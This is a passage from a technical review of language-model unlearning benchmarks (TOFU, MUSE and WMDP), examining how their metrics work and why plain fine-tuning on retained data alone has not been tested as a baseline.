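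The study has no retrained model because retraining would have taken too much computation. For the Harry Potter task, the original models, before Yao and colleagues trained them on the book, could have served as a partial substitute without further training. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) includes this comparison in a similar test with the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The original models might have read some Harry Potter in pretraining, so they would be an imperfect reference, but their leak rates would have shown how often a model passes the threshold without being fine-tuned on the book. If the original Llama 2 also scored close to 81%, the baseline would have had almost nothing to remove on this measure.

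## TOFU: facts about invented authors

The BookCorpus experiments had no retrained model to serve as a reference. TOFU, with its invented authors, makes one cheap to produce.

*Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 72 papers on language-model unlearning and found that 31% used TOFU or WMDP, a benchmark about hazardous knowledge. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) still counts TOFU among the most widely used unlearning benchmarks. Results for plain retain-only fine-tuning on TOFU are very hard to find, even though it should be the best place to see how this baseline does on a language model.

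### The invented authors

Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, 4,000 pairs in total. In an early trial, most of GPT-4's authors were born in the 1970s, and their book titles were full of "echoes" and "whispers". For the final version, the researchers set each author's birthplace, birth year, gender, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and took words for the titles from real books. Without more varied authors, a model could guess many of a forgotten author's details from the retained ones.

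The target model learns all 4,000 pairs in five passes. This raised Llama-2-7B's ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with the right answers, from 0.364 to 0.985, and the smaller Phi-1.5's from 0.440 to 0.869. The task is then to make the model forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors (2, 10 or 20 people) and keep the rest.

For Llama-2-7B, the ROUGE ceiling is 0.985 and the floor is roughly 0.364. The retrained model scores a little above that floor on authors it has never seen. *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers* (2025) reports a ROUGE of 0.39 on the two forgotten authors in the 1% split, and an average probability of 0.18 for the correct answer. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) uses a separate leakage score, which for Llama-3.1-8B is 98.25 for the target model and 23.75 for the retrained model.

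### Truth ratio and forget quality

ROUGE only measures the one answer a model writes. TOFU's main measure of forgetting instead compares how likely the model finds right and wrong answers to the same question. GPT-4 rewords the correct answer and also writes five wrong answers in the same form. For one invented author, the reworded answer names historical fiction as her main genre, and a wrong answer names romance. The truth ratio for a question *q* is

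R = (average over the wrong answers of P(wrong answer | *q*)^(1/length)) / P(reworded right answer | *q*)^(1/length)

The exponents correct for the number of tokens, since longer answers tend to be less probable. The ratio is low if the model has learned the fact and near 1 if it hasn't. Maini and colleagues use a reworded version of the correct answer because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording used in training.

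Forget quality compares these ratios with the retrained model's. Each model has one truth ratio for every forget-set question. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test plots the two sets of ratios as cumulative curves and finds *D*, the largest vertical gap between them. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the chance of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. With *n* questions, the formula in the TOFU paper's appendix works out as

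p = 2 · e^(−*n* · *D*²)

A value near 1 means the test cannot tell the models apart, and the usual pass mark is 0.05. On the 10% split, a Llama-2-7B that has forgotten nothing scores about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹. (An appendix table puts it at 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹, a difference of no practical importance.) The same table gives scores for the other splits, and for a Llama-2-7B that nobody had taught any of the authors:

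| Split | Questions to forget | Forget quality, nothing forgotten | Forget quality, never taught any authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.165 |
| 5% | 200 | 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.030 |
| 10% | 400 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.0031 |

In the last column, a model that has never seen the authors fails the test on the two larger splits, even though it has nothing to unlearn. Presumably it fails because it has not learned the style of the answers either. The test works as intended when both models have learned that style. Maini and colleagues compared retrained models from different splits on questions that none of them had seen, and got p-values between 0.77 and 0.99.

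TOFU measures both forget quality and model utility. Utility covers the retained authors, real authors and general facts about the world, each scored on probability, ROUGE and a rescaled truth ratio. It is the harmonic mean of these nine scores, so a single score near zero brings utility close to zero.

### How few updates the compute limit allows

TOFU's compute limit is proportional to the size of the forget set, though Maini and colleagues concede that a strictly linear limit may not be the best choice.

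TOFU tested four methods within this limit: gradient ascent, gradient difference, KL minimisation and preference optimisation. Retain-only fine-tuning was not one of them. KL minimisation raises the loss on the forget set while keeping the model's predictions on retained authors close to the original ones. Preference optimisation trains the model to answer questions about forgotten authors with phrases such as "I don't know".

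All four ran for five epochs with 32 questions per batch and a learning rate of 0.00001. Each epoch was one pass through the forget set, along with at most the same number of retained questions. The 1% split has 40 questions in its forget set, so training on it took 40 × 5 / 32, or about 6, updates.

| Training run | Questions per pass | Updates in five passes |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, 1% split | 40 | 6 |
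| Within the limit, 5% split | 200 | 31 |
| Within the limit, 10% split | 400 | 63 |
| All retained questions, 10% split | 3,600 | 563 |
| Original teaching of all the authors | 4,000 | 625 |

A retain-only run within the limit would train on only part of the retain set, about 200 of the 3,960 retained questions on the 1% split and 2,000 of 3,600 on the 10% split. The learning rate also rises gradually during the first epoch, so the earliest updates are weaker than later ones.

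With six updates on the 1% split, none of the four tested methods raised forget quality above 0.001 on Phi-1.5 or 0.01 on Llama-2-7B, even though all four train directly on questions about the forgotten authors. Doubling the training to ten epochs did not raise forget quality above 0.05 for any of them on Phi-1.5. Six updates on retained authors alone would almost certainly do less, so we would learn little about the baseline if it failed after so few.

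Five full passes over the 3,600 retained questions would be a much better test. They would take 563 updates, the same number needed to fine-tune the retrained model from the original Llama-2-7B, so this would not be a practical alternative to retraining on TOFU. It would be useful as a control, because the two runs would differ only in whether the starting weights had already learned the authors to be forgotten.

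Later papers train for more updates but still define an epoch as one pass over the forget set. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* trains its baselines for ten epochs, or 125 updates on the 10% split. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) uses smaller batches of 16 and tries between 3 and 12 epochs for most of its methods, or 75 to 300 updates. Its learning rates are up to four times TOFU's.

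### The missing baseline

A search of the TOFU literature up to October 2026 found no run of plain retain-only fine-tuning, though one may exist. There are therefore no standard figures for the baseline's ROUGE, forget quality or utility. Several published results look similar to this baseline but measure something else.

The row labels in TOFU tables are easy to misread. In *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, "Finetuned" is the target model before any unlearning, with a forget quality of 1.88 × 10⁻²². "Retain" is the retrained model, which has a forget quality of 1 because the test compares it with itself.

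In *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, Liang and Li (2025) use ordinary fine-tuning as a baseline on CIFAR-10 and list a method called "GD" on TOFU. Their caption expands "GD" as gradient descent, which could mean training on the retain set alone, but it more likely means gradient difference. With 50 easily learned questions to forget, their measure of how much forgotten text the model can reproduce almost exactly fell from 0.597 to 0.348 under "GD" and to 0.344 under gradient ascent. Training without a forget term would be unlikely to match gradient ascent so closely.

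*Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (Cai, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tests a method called ROSU on TOFU. Each update combines a forgetting step, which raises the loss on the forget set, with a retain step, which lowers the loss on the retain set. The retain step resembles retain-only fine-tuning, but ROSU computes it at weights temporarily shifted to make the model worse on the forget set. The forget set would therefore still influence training even if the forgetting step were removed.

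*Revisiting the Past* (2025) fine-tunes a model on retained authors alone to find which direction that training moves the weights. However, it starts from a checkpoint that was not trained on any TOFU authors, so there is nothing to forget. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) includes a TOFU ablation that drops the retain loss and keeps the forget loss, to test whether its method still works without retained data.

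OpenUnlearning, the shared code library from Dorna and colleagues, has most of the code needed to test retain-only fine-tuning, but does not include it among its nine unlearning methods. They tuned gradient difference over five learning rates and four retain weights, but list no setting with a forget weight of zero, which would make it retain-only fine-tuning. Anyone who tries this would need to check the number of updates, because the library loads retained examples alongside the forget set. On the 10% split, an epoch would probably cover only 400 of the 3,600 retained questions.

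Their comparison also provides reference points for a retain-only run. On a combined forgetting score, where higher means less remaining knowledge, the target model gets 0.00 and the retrained model 0.31. Gradient difference gets 0.97, far above the 0.31 where it should have stopped. A retain-only run would start at 0.00 and could be judged by how close it gets to 0.31.

### Whether the retained authors keep the answers alive

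In TOFU, the retained and forgotten authors are unusually similar. GPT-4 wrote all the biographies from one template, and the answers are full sentences in the same style. A model trained further on the retained authors will keep answering in that style, which is enough for a ROUGE of about 0.4 on questions about the forgotten authors.

A model can't learn the forgotten facts from the retained questions. Thaker and colleagues point out that every TOFU pair concerns a single author. A retained author may share a genre or a birthplace with a forgotten one, but nothing in the retained data links those details to the forgotten author's name. If the model can still answer questions about forgotten authors, it is because training on other authors leaves the links it already learned in place or even strengthens them.

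Cai and colleagues have evidence on this point. They compared the gradients of the two losses, meaning the directions in which a change to the weights would raise each loss fastest. In all their settings, the forget and retain gradients pointed in broadly similar directions, and on TOFU the similarity was high. For a small retain-only step with learning rate η, the loss on the forget set changes by approximately

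change in L(*F*, *w*) ≈ −η · (forget gradient · retain gradient)

When the gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and the loss on the forget set falls. Training on the retained authors should therefore make the correct answers about forgotten authors slightly more likely at first. The approximation only holds for small steps, so hundreds of updates could have a different effect.

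Maini and colleagues' results for gradient difference are consistent with this. As Llama-2-7B forgot the authors in the 5% split, its ROUGE on the retained authors also dropped sharply. Its score on real authors fell less, and its score on general facts hardly changed. If suppressing answers about some invented authors also suppresses answers about the others, then training that preserves the retained answers plausibly also preserves those the model is meant to forget.

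In some runs of gradient difference and preference optimisation, forget quality rose while utility collapsed, then fell as utility recovered. Maini and colleagues attribute this to an unstable balance between the two losses. The retain loss may have restored some of the forgotten answers, but forget quality could also have fallen because the model moved away from the retrained one in some other way.

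This evidence doesn't separate the effect of shared phrasing from that of other similarities, such as all the questions being about writers. A direct test would compare two fine-tuning runs of equal length, one on the retained authors and one on ordinary text in a different style. If shared phrasing preserves the answers, the model trained on ordinary text should forget more.

### Whether forget quality would show a small loss

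If retain-only fine-tuning did remove a little knowledge, a table that rounds forget quality to two decimal places might not show it. On the 10% split, a forget quality of 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ corresponds to a gap of about 0.33 between the two curves. Narrowing that gap by a tenth would raise forget quality several thousand times, to about 10⁻¹⁵, but the table would still show 0.00 for both models. For forget quality to pass 0.05, the gap would have to shrink to less than 0.10, a reduction of roughly 70%.

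The 1% split is easier to pass because it has only 40 questions. The gap there starts at about 0.45 and only has to fall to 0.30, a reduction of about a third. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) reports that most methods reach an acceptable forget quality at 1% but few do at 10%, and attributes this to the smaller amount of unlearning needed at 1%. The weaker statistical test is probably also part of the reason.

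A small loss would show up in forget quality only as a change in its order of magnitude, which is easy to misinterpret. *Revisiting the Past* calls the measure "highly sensitive" and moves it to the appendix. Some papers, including *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, also use forget quality to choose which training epoch to report. For a baseline whose true effect is close to zero, that would favour whichever epoch scored higher by chance.

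The p-value also doesn't indicate the direction in which a model differs from the retrained model. A Llama-2-7B with random weights scores 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ on the 10% split, about the same as a model that retains the facts about every author. Maini and colleagues had expected a random model to score high, since it should assign right and wrong answers about equal probability. But the retrained model's truth ratios vary from question to question, and a model whose ratios are all close to 1 would have a very different distribution. A low forget quality alone therefore cannot show that a model retains the knowledge.

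The average truth ratio is easier to interpret. In *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, it is 0.475 for the target model and 0.627 for the retrained one, so a retain-only model's score between the two would show how far it had moved. Definitions vary between papers, however. Dorna and colleagues divide the probability of the right answer by the sum of the probabilities of the right and wrong answers, so in their version a higher number means more knowledge.

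Dorna and colleagues also tested how well each measure detects knowledge. They trained 30 small models on the facts to be forgotten and 30 without them, then calculated how often each measure ranked a model from the first group above one from the second. The truth ratio did so 95% of the time, probability 82% and ROUGE 79%. Some of the models learned the facts from biographies or reworded answers, which made the original wording harder to match than in a normal TOFU run. ROUGE is therefore probably somewhat better in ordinary use than this result suggests.

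ROUGE can still mislead badly. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) reports ROUGE and probability directly. In its results, a version of preference optimisation cut ROUGE on the forget set to 0.36, close to the floor. The model had stopped writing the correct answers, but it still assigned them an average probability of 0.84.

Retain-only fine-tuning doesn't teach the model a replacement answer, so this mismatch is less of a concern. A fall in ROUGE from 0.98 to 0.92 would be about a tenth of the way to the retrained model's score. If probability and the truth ratio moved by a similar fraction and utility stayed the same, that would be reasonable evidence that the model had actually forgotten a little.

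### What TOFU's questions miss

TOFU tests models on the same questions they learned from, so a high score partly reflects memorised sentences. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on TOFU. The model assigned an average probability of 0.99 to the trained wording and 0.12 to unseen rewordings. Training the model on several versions of each answer raised the average for unseen rewordings only to 0.16.

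The drop makes the model seem to have learned less than it did, because even a model that knows a fact gives any particular rewording of a long answer a low probability. When Wu and colleagues used a different dataset and scored only the missing part of a short sentence, the same model gave unseen wordings a probability of 0.47. Even so, retain-only fine-tuning could make the exact trained sentence less probable without removing the fact, and the probability of that sentence would then overstate the forgetting. Dorna and colleagues now use reworded questions in their comparisons.

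The dataset is also so regular that a method can score well without any unlearning. Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that searches each question and answer for the name of a forgotten author and, if it finds one, replaces the answer with a refusal. It blocked every forgotten question on the 1% and 5% splits and 99.7% on the 10% split, and left all the retained questions alone. The model's weights had not changed at all. (Forget quality would not reward this, since a refusal looks nothing like the retrained model's invented answers.)

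They then asked about one forgotten and one retained author in the same prompt. A retrained model made up an answer about the forgotten author and got the retained one right. The preference-optimised model tended to refuse both questions, though it did well when asked about retained authors alone. *BLUR* (2025) found a similar problem with a version of gradient ascent that holds predictions on retained data steady. Its ROUGE on retained questions fell from 0.59 to 0.38 when they shared a prompt with forgotten ones.

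In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) object to TOFU's set-up. In a deployed model, the unwanted facts are entangled with everything else it has learned, whereas TOFU adds them in one short round of fine-tuning at the end. A TOFU result from fine-tuning on retained data only would therefore apply to injected knowledge, and would not show whether pretrained knowledge is easier or harder to remove.

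## MUSE: news articles and the Harry Potter books

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels, real documents of the kind that copyright holders sue over, whereas TOFU uses short answers about fictional people. *MUSE* still injects the knowledge into the model. For each corpus, it starts with a 7-billion-parameter base model that had not seen the text, and makes the target and retrained models from it in the same way as TOFU.

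### The two corpora

For News, Lee and colleagues collected BBC articles from after August 2023 and split them at random into forget, retain and held-out sets. The base model is Llama 2, which came out before then. (Some of the articles must be older. Klochkov (2025), in *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models*, prints a test question about three German nuclear plants going offline, which happened in April 2023. Llama 2's pretraining data ends in September 2022, so the model would not have read that article either.)

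For Books, the forget set is text from the novels (four of them, according to Klochkov). The retain set consists of articles from a Harry Potter fan wiki. The base model is ICLM-7B, whose pretraining data did not include the novels.

The MUSE paper gives two sizes for the Books forget set. A table comparing MUSE with TOFU lists 3.3 million tokens, while three other tables list 1.1 million. The smaller figure is almost certainly right, because 3.3 million tokens would be about twice the length of the whole series. The larger figure probably belongs to News. Lee and colleagues enlarged the News forget set from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens to test bigger deletion requests, and their detailed statistics also list 3.3 million for News. *Unilogit* (2025) supports this reading. It counts 3,554 forget passages and 3,555 retain passages in News, and runs unlearning on 889 of the forget passages, a quarter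 of them.

| Corpus | Forget set | Retain set for testing | Retain set for training | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.8 million tokens (3.3 million enlarged) | 1.6 million | 1.6 million | 2.0 million |
| Books | 1.1 million | 0.5 million | 0.2 million | 0.6 million |

The retain data comes in two parts so that no unlearning method trains directly on the text that the test questions are based on. The target model was trained on both parts.

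### Copying, answering and leaking

MUSE has three measures of forgetting. Verbatim memorisation, or VerbMem, tests whether a model can recite a forgotten passage. The model gets the opening of the passage and continues it:

VerbMem = average over forget passages of ROUGE(model's continuation, real continuation)

This version of ROUGE looks for the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. Knowledge memorisation, or KnowMem, tests whether the model can answer questions about the content:

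KnowMem = average over questions of ROUGE(model's answer, right answer)

GPT-4 wrote the questions from excerpts of the text and was instructed to avoid any that a reader could answer from common knowledge. Each answer is a short phrase copied from the excerpt. The same score on questions about the retain set measures how useful the model still is.

The third measure, privacy leakage, uses a membership inference attack that examines the tokens a model found least likely in each passage. AUC is a number from 0 to 1 for how well the attack separates the forget set from the held-out set, with 0.5 meaning chance:

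PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

MUSE reports all three scores multiplied by 100. With the attack's sign convention, a model that has clearly memorized the forget set has an AUC near 0 and a PrivLeak near −100. A large positive PrivLeak means that the model assigns unusually low probability to the forgotten text, which also reveals that someone tried to remove it. The retrained News model has an AUC of 0.47, so the highest possible PrivLeak on News is about +113.

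PrivLeak is the hardest of the three metrics to trust. *GUARD* (2025) repeats a warning about interpreting it on News, because the articles' content depends on when they were written. On Books, gradient ascent produced a model that scored zero on every question and recitation, but its PrivLeak was −25, which MUSE classifies as too little unlearning.

### The room between the target and the retrained model

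These are the scores for the two reference models:

| Measure | News, target | News, retrained | Books, target | Books, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerbMem, forget set | 58.4 | 20.8 | 99.8 | 14.3 |
| KnowMem, forget set | 63.9 | 33.1 | 59.4 | 28.9 |
| PrivLeak | −99.8 | 0 | −57.5 | 0 |
| KnowMem, retain set | 55.2 | 55.0 | 66.9 | 74.5 |

Retain-only fine-tuning would start from the target model's scores and, if it worked, move towards the retrained model's. Its scores could also fall outside that range, since fine-tuning could strengthen the knowledge it was meant to remove or damage the model until it scored below the retrained one.

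The Books target recites the novels almost perfectly. The retrained model's score of 14.3 shows how much overlap a model gets just by writing something plausible, and the BookCorpus test had no such figure. VerbMem on Books would also be the best place to catch a small effect, because the target's 95% confidence interval runs only from 99.8 to 99.9, compared with 58.7 to 69.0 for KnowMem on News. A five-point fall in KnowMem on News would be a sixth of the way to the retrained model's score and could still be hard to tell from noise, although comparing the two models question by question would help.

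A model's VerbMem score can fall while the model retains the facts. One of Klochkov's comparison methods pushes the target model's predictions on the forget set towards those of a much smaller model. On News, it cut VerbMem from 56.3 to 21.3, about the same as the retrained model, but KnowMem barely changed, going from 64.2 to 64.4.

The questions also cover little of the corpus. Klochkov counts 100 of them for the News forget set. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) kept only the forget sentences that overlapped with the answers to those questions, which left 454. It judged that MUSE could not support robust conclusions, including about the paper's own method.

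### Eight methods, none of them retain-only

Lee and colleagues tested eight methods, none of which is retain-only fine-tuning. Two are gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation (NPO). NPO makes the forget text less likely than it was under the target model, with updates that weaken as the text's probability falls. Four more combine each of these two methods with one of two retain terms. The last two, task vectors and Who's Harry Potter, first train the target model further on the forget set. Task vectors then shifts the target model's weights in the opposite direction, and Who's Harry Potter does the same to its predictions.

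One of the two retain terms is the loss the baseline uses, which is the ordinary next-token loss on the retain data set aside for training. Lee and colleagues call it "gradient descent on the retain set". Adding it to gradient ascent gives gradient difference. The other retain term keeps the model's predictions close to the target model's, so training on it alone would leave the model unchanged.

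A search of the MUSE literature up to November 2026 found no retain-only run, and no run with the forgetting weight set to zero, on either News or Books. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) comes closest, with a search over retain weights from 2 to 300. At 300 the forgetting loss would have very little influence, but it is still present, and the search was meant to find the best balance for each method rather than to show what happens as the forgetting loss's relative weight approaches zero.

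Computing time can't be the reason for the gap. On Lee and colleagues' eight graphics cards, an update with a single loss term took 4.14 seconds and covered 65,536 tokens. Ten passes over the News retain data used for training would take about 244 updates, or 17 minutes. On Books, ten passes would take only about 31 updates, so a run that changed nothing would be weak evidence against the baseline.

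Results for NPO with the ordinary retain loss give a rough idea of what to expect from fine-tuning on retained data alone on News. After ten epochs, VerbMem had fallen to 1.2, but KnowMem was still 54.6, less than a third of the way from the target model's score to the retrained model's. The score on retained questions had meanwhile dropped from 55.2 to 40.5. NPO works directly on the forgotten articles and still leaves that many answers in place, so training on other articles alone would very probably leave more. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) found the same difficulty with newer methods, none of which matched the retrained model's forgetting on News questions while keeping more than two thirds of the original model's usefulness.

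On Books, NPO with the ordinary retain loss brought both VerbMem and KnowMem to zero after one epoch and cut the retained score to 22.8. The model was broken, so this result doesn't support the same inference and is weak evidence of what the retain term preserves.

The baseline needs a training length set in advance on Books, because the target model already meets MUSE's stopping condition. MUSE stops once the score on retained questions falls below the retrained model's, and the Books target starts at 66.9 against 74.5. Klochkov also measured the Books target at 26.3% on a four-option general-knowledge test, about what guessing would get, so further general damage would hardly show on that test.

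### When the retain set covers the same story

The retain set for Books is a fan wiki that restates what happens in the novels. Training on it may therefore refresh some of the knowledge the model is supposed to forget, which makes Books an awkward test of retain-only fine-tuning. In *EvoMU*, Batorski and Swoboda (2026) call Books the harder, entangled case of the two. *GROM* (2026), which edits a model's weights in one step, needed a retain weight of 80 on Books, compared with 10 on News, to protect related knowledge that the model is allowed to keep.

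Some of the knowledge the baseline kept on Books would not count as a failure, because the retrained model also learned the facts in the wiki. Unlearning should remove only the facts that appear in the novels but not in the wiki.

The retrained model's score roughly indicates how much a model can learn about the novels from the wiki. It got 28.9 on questions about the novels, slightly less than the 33.1 that the retrained News model got on articles it had never seen. The wiki therefore doesn't seem to supply many of the answers, which makes sense given questions such as what Aunt Petunia tells her son (there is more in the frying pan). If a retain-only model still scored near 59 on Books, wiki articles that directly repeat the answers would explain little of that score. The more likely problem is that training on text about the same characters could keep the model's associations with the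 novels active, even when that text doesn't contain the answers.

The base model also matters. *Revisiting the Past* repeated the Books test with OLMo-2-7B and a Llama 3 model instead of ICLM-7B. If a base model learned facts about Harry Potter in pretraining, leaving the novels out of the fine-tuning data cannot remove them, so a model fine-tuned on the wiki alone is not a clean reference.

News has less overlap of this kind, since most BBC articles don't retell one another. But a random split can put one report on a strike or election in the forget set and another report on the same event in the retain set. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) describes significant overlap in names, phrasing and themes between MUSE's forget and retain sets. Its method checks whether a query concerns forgotten material, and it wrongly blocked many retained questions, which lowered the retained score from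 0.569 to 0.380 on News and from 0.420 to 0.400 on Books. By that measure, the forget and retain sets are more entangled in News than in Books, at least in wording.

Two later benchmarks control the overlap between the forget and retain sets. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built DUSK from 120 invented professors, described in five documents with different styles, such as an interview and a career timeline. Sixty of the professors appear in every document, and each document also describes twelve who appear in no other. One document is the forget set and the other four are the retain set. Separate scores measure whether a model has lost the twelve professors unique to the forget set and kept the sixty shared ones. Retain-only fine-tuning would train the model again on the sixty but not on the twelve, so DUSK could distinguish refreshed knowledge from knowledge that survived without further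 training. Jeung and colleagues tested nine unlearning methods and found that most could remove the wording of the forgotten document, but often failed to remove its unique facts without harming the shared ones.

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) argue that most benchmarks make forget and retain data too different, the opposite of the complaint about Books, and that this makes unlearning methods look more effective than they are. Besides the combined questions described earlier, their benchmark, BLUR, includes texts for fine-tuning a model after unlearning, ranked by how close they are to the forgotten topic. For Harry Potter, the closest text is about the character, the next is about wizards and magic in general, and the most distant is meaningless filler Latin. None of them contains the answers to the test questions. Hu and colleagues note that harmless text revives forgotten knowledge especially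 well when it overlaps with the forget set. A fan wiki might have the same indirect effect.

### Unrelated training after unlearning

Even text with no connection to the forget set can bring answers back. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, unlearned both MUSE corpora with NPO, then fine-tuned the resulting models on six ordinary tasks. These are their scores on the forget sets, with Lee and colleagues' retrained models for comparison:

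| Model | News VerbMem | News KnowMem | Books VerbMem | Books KnowMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 58.4 | 63.9 | 99.8 | 59.4 |
| After NPO | 2.5 | 40.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Then school maths problems (GSM8K) | 35.4 | 52.7 | 9.7 | 38.0 |
| Then sorting news by topic (AGNews) | 14.0 | 53.9 | 1.4 | 36.4 |
| Then film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 3.6 | 44.1 | 1.6 | 31.9 |
| Then commonsense pronoun puzzles (WinoGrande) | 57.3 | 65.0 | 2.9 | 38.0 |
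| Then sentence-pair logic (MNLI) | 32.5 | 48.6 | 8.6 | 33.4 |
| Then spotting duplicate questions (QQP) | 33.5 | 54.2 | 9.6 | 31.6 |
| Retrained model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 14.3 | 28.9 |

Fine-tuning on each task raised every score. On News, the pronoun puzzles almost completely restored the model's ability to recite the articles and answer questions about them. No other task came close, and Wang and colleagues don't report repeated runs. How much returned had little to do with how similar the task was to the articles, since maths problems restored more of the articles' wording than classifying other news stories did.

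Fine-tuning raised scores on the Books questions from zero, but three of the six fine-tuned models score within the confidence interval of a model that never read the novels (28.9, with an interval from 22.1 to 35.7). Fine-tuning may have done little more than make a broken model able to answer questions again. It also did not restore the wording of the novels, since all six VerbMem scores are below the retrained model's. The evidence for recovered knowledge therefore comes mainly from News, where the fine-tuned models scored well above the retrained one.

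Klochkov found something similar on News with a different unlearning method. Fine-tuning the unlearned model on general instructions and answers raised KnowMem from 40.2 to 58.1 and accuracy on the general-knowledge test from 33.2% to 40.8%. Some of the apparent forgetting had been a loss of the general ability to answer questions. Instruction data is unlikely to contain the facts in those BBC articles, so Klochkov concludes that the model's weights still held them after unlearning.

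These experiments start from models in which an unlearning method has suppressed the knowledge, while retain-only fine-tuning starts from a model that can still use it. The experiments therefore don't measure the baseline, but they are evidence against the idea that ordinary training steadily erodes knowledge of whatever it leaves out. Wang and colleagues assume that fine-tuning alone cannot unlearn, but their MUSE results don't test this because they did not fine-tune the original target models on the same six tasks.

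## WMDP: hazardous biology learned in pretraining

Unlike TOFU and MUSE, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests knowledge that ordinary models picked up in pretraining. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presented it as a way to measure and reduce malicious use of language models. Of the three benchmarks, it most closely matches the situation of a developer whose finished model contains too much information about a dangerous subject.

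### How the benchmark works

WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions, each with four options, that experts wrote on biology (1,273 questions), cybersecurity (1,987) and chemistry. The questions test background knowledge that is fairly harmless itself but tends to go with dangerous knowledge.

WMDP also comes with text for unlearning methods to train on, and *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the biology part. The forget corpus is 24,453 scientific papers, including those the test questions are based on. The retain corpus is 66,360 papers on general biology, which Li and colleagues screened by keyword to exclude the questions' topics. Many researchers, including Ling and colleagues, train on WikiText instead of these general papers. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses WikiText for both biology and cybersecurity,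 and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) also uses it as the retain set.

Both are only stand-ins for the rest of the model's training data. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, point out that researchers who remove capabilities use "forget set" and "retain set" more loosely than privacy researchers do, to mean examples that show what the model should and shouldn't be able to do. These need not come from its training data.

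WMDP evaluations usually have no retrained model to compare with. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) calls retraining infeasible for Zephyr-7B and instead uses 25%, the score from guessing. It notes that a real retrained model would probably score at least that much. Success on WMDP therefore usually means that the score falls towards 25% while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, changes little.

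Methods with a forget term can bring accuracy close to 25%. Li and colleagues' method, RMU, pushes the model's activations on forget text in a random direction and holds them steady on retain text. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, RMU lowered Mistral-7B's score on the biology questions from 67.5% to 30.9% and Llama 3 8B's from 71.0% to 27.8%. Their MMLU scores fell by 2.7 and 4.1 points, respectively. Scores fell more in neighbouring subjects, with Mistral's score on college medicine dropping from 57.8% to 44.3%.

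### Which text counts as retained

Retain-only fine-tuning on WMDP requires deciding which data to leave out. The obvious choice is the forget corpus, which makes sense only if the model learned the answers from those documents or similar ones. To check how well the corpus matches the questions, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, searched it for words of at least seven characters from each correct answer, excluding common words. They found at least one of these words for 92.9% of the biology questions and 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions.

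So more than half of the cybersecurity answers have no such word in common with the corpus. Many of the matches are also coincidental. Hu and colleagues read the first five cybersecurity matches and found only one that was really related, a document showing a similar command in the same software. In another, the word "special" in an answer about passwords matched "specially" in a document about graphics memory on phones. A third question is about the output of a short program, which a model has to work out rather than remember.

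From this sample, they estimate that the answers to about 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions can be learned from the forget corpus. This estimate is very rough. A fifth of 46.1% is about 9%, and one real match in a sample of five is compatible with a true match rate anywhere between about 1% and 72%.

They did not read any of the biology matches. Some of those must be accidents too, since a collection of 24,453 papers will contain most biological terms. But the evidence of real overlap is better in biology, because the corpus includes the papers that the questions came from. O'Brien and colleagues also found that training on the corpus raised the biology scores of models that had seen little text on the topic.

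A model could still have learned the same facts from a lecture transcript, a news article or an exam paper. If "retained" meant everything outside the forget corpus, the retained text would include many of these sources, and training on it would partly reteach the answers. A fair test would have to define the retained text by subject and filter the whole pretraining corpus accordingly, which would remove far more than the supplied papers. O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter removed 8.42% of about 410 million web documents, or roughly 35 million, and their most lenient filter removed 0.94%, or almost 4 million.

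Hazardous and harmless knowledge are also hard to separate within biology. O'Brien and colleagues used MMLU to measure harmless biology knowledge, but left out its virology and medical genetics questions because these overlapped too much with WMDP.

Training on biology text could raise the WMDP score without teaching any of the answers. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the forget corpus with false facts, then trained filtered models on the result. They expected scores on the hazardous topics to fall, but the scores often rose. They suspect that text resembling biology writing made the models better at guessing. A retain-only run on general biology papers might have the same effect, so a small rise in its score would not show that the papers contained hazardous facts.

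### Shortcuts in the questions

A model can answer many WMDP questions without the knowledge they are meant to test. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on biology. O'Brien and colleagues showed three other language models the four answers without the question, and the models still picked the right one 50% to 55% of the time.

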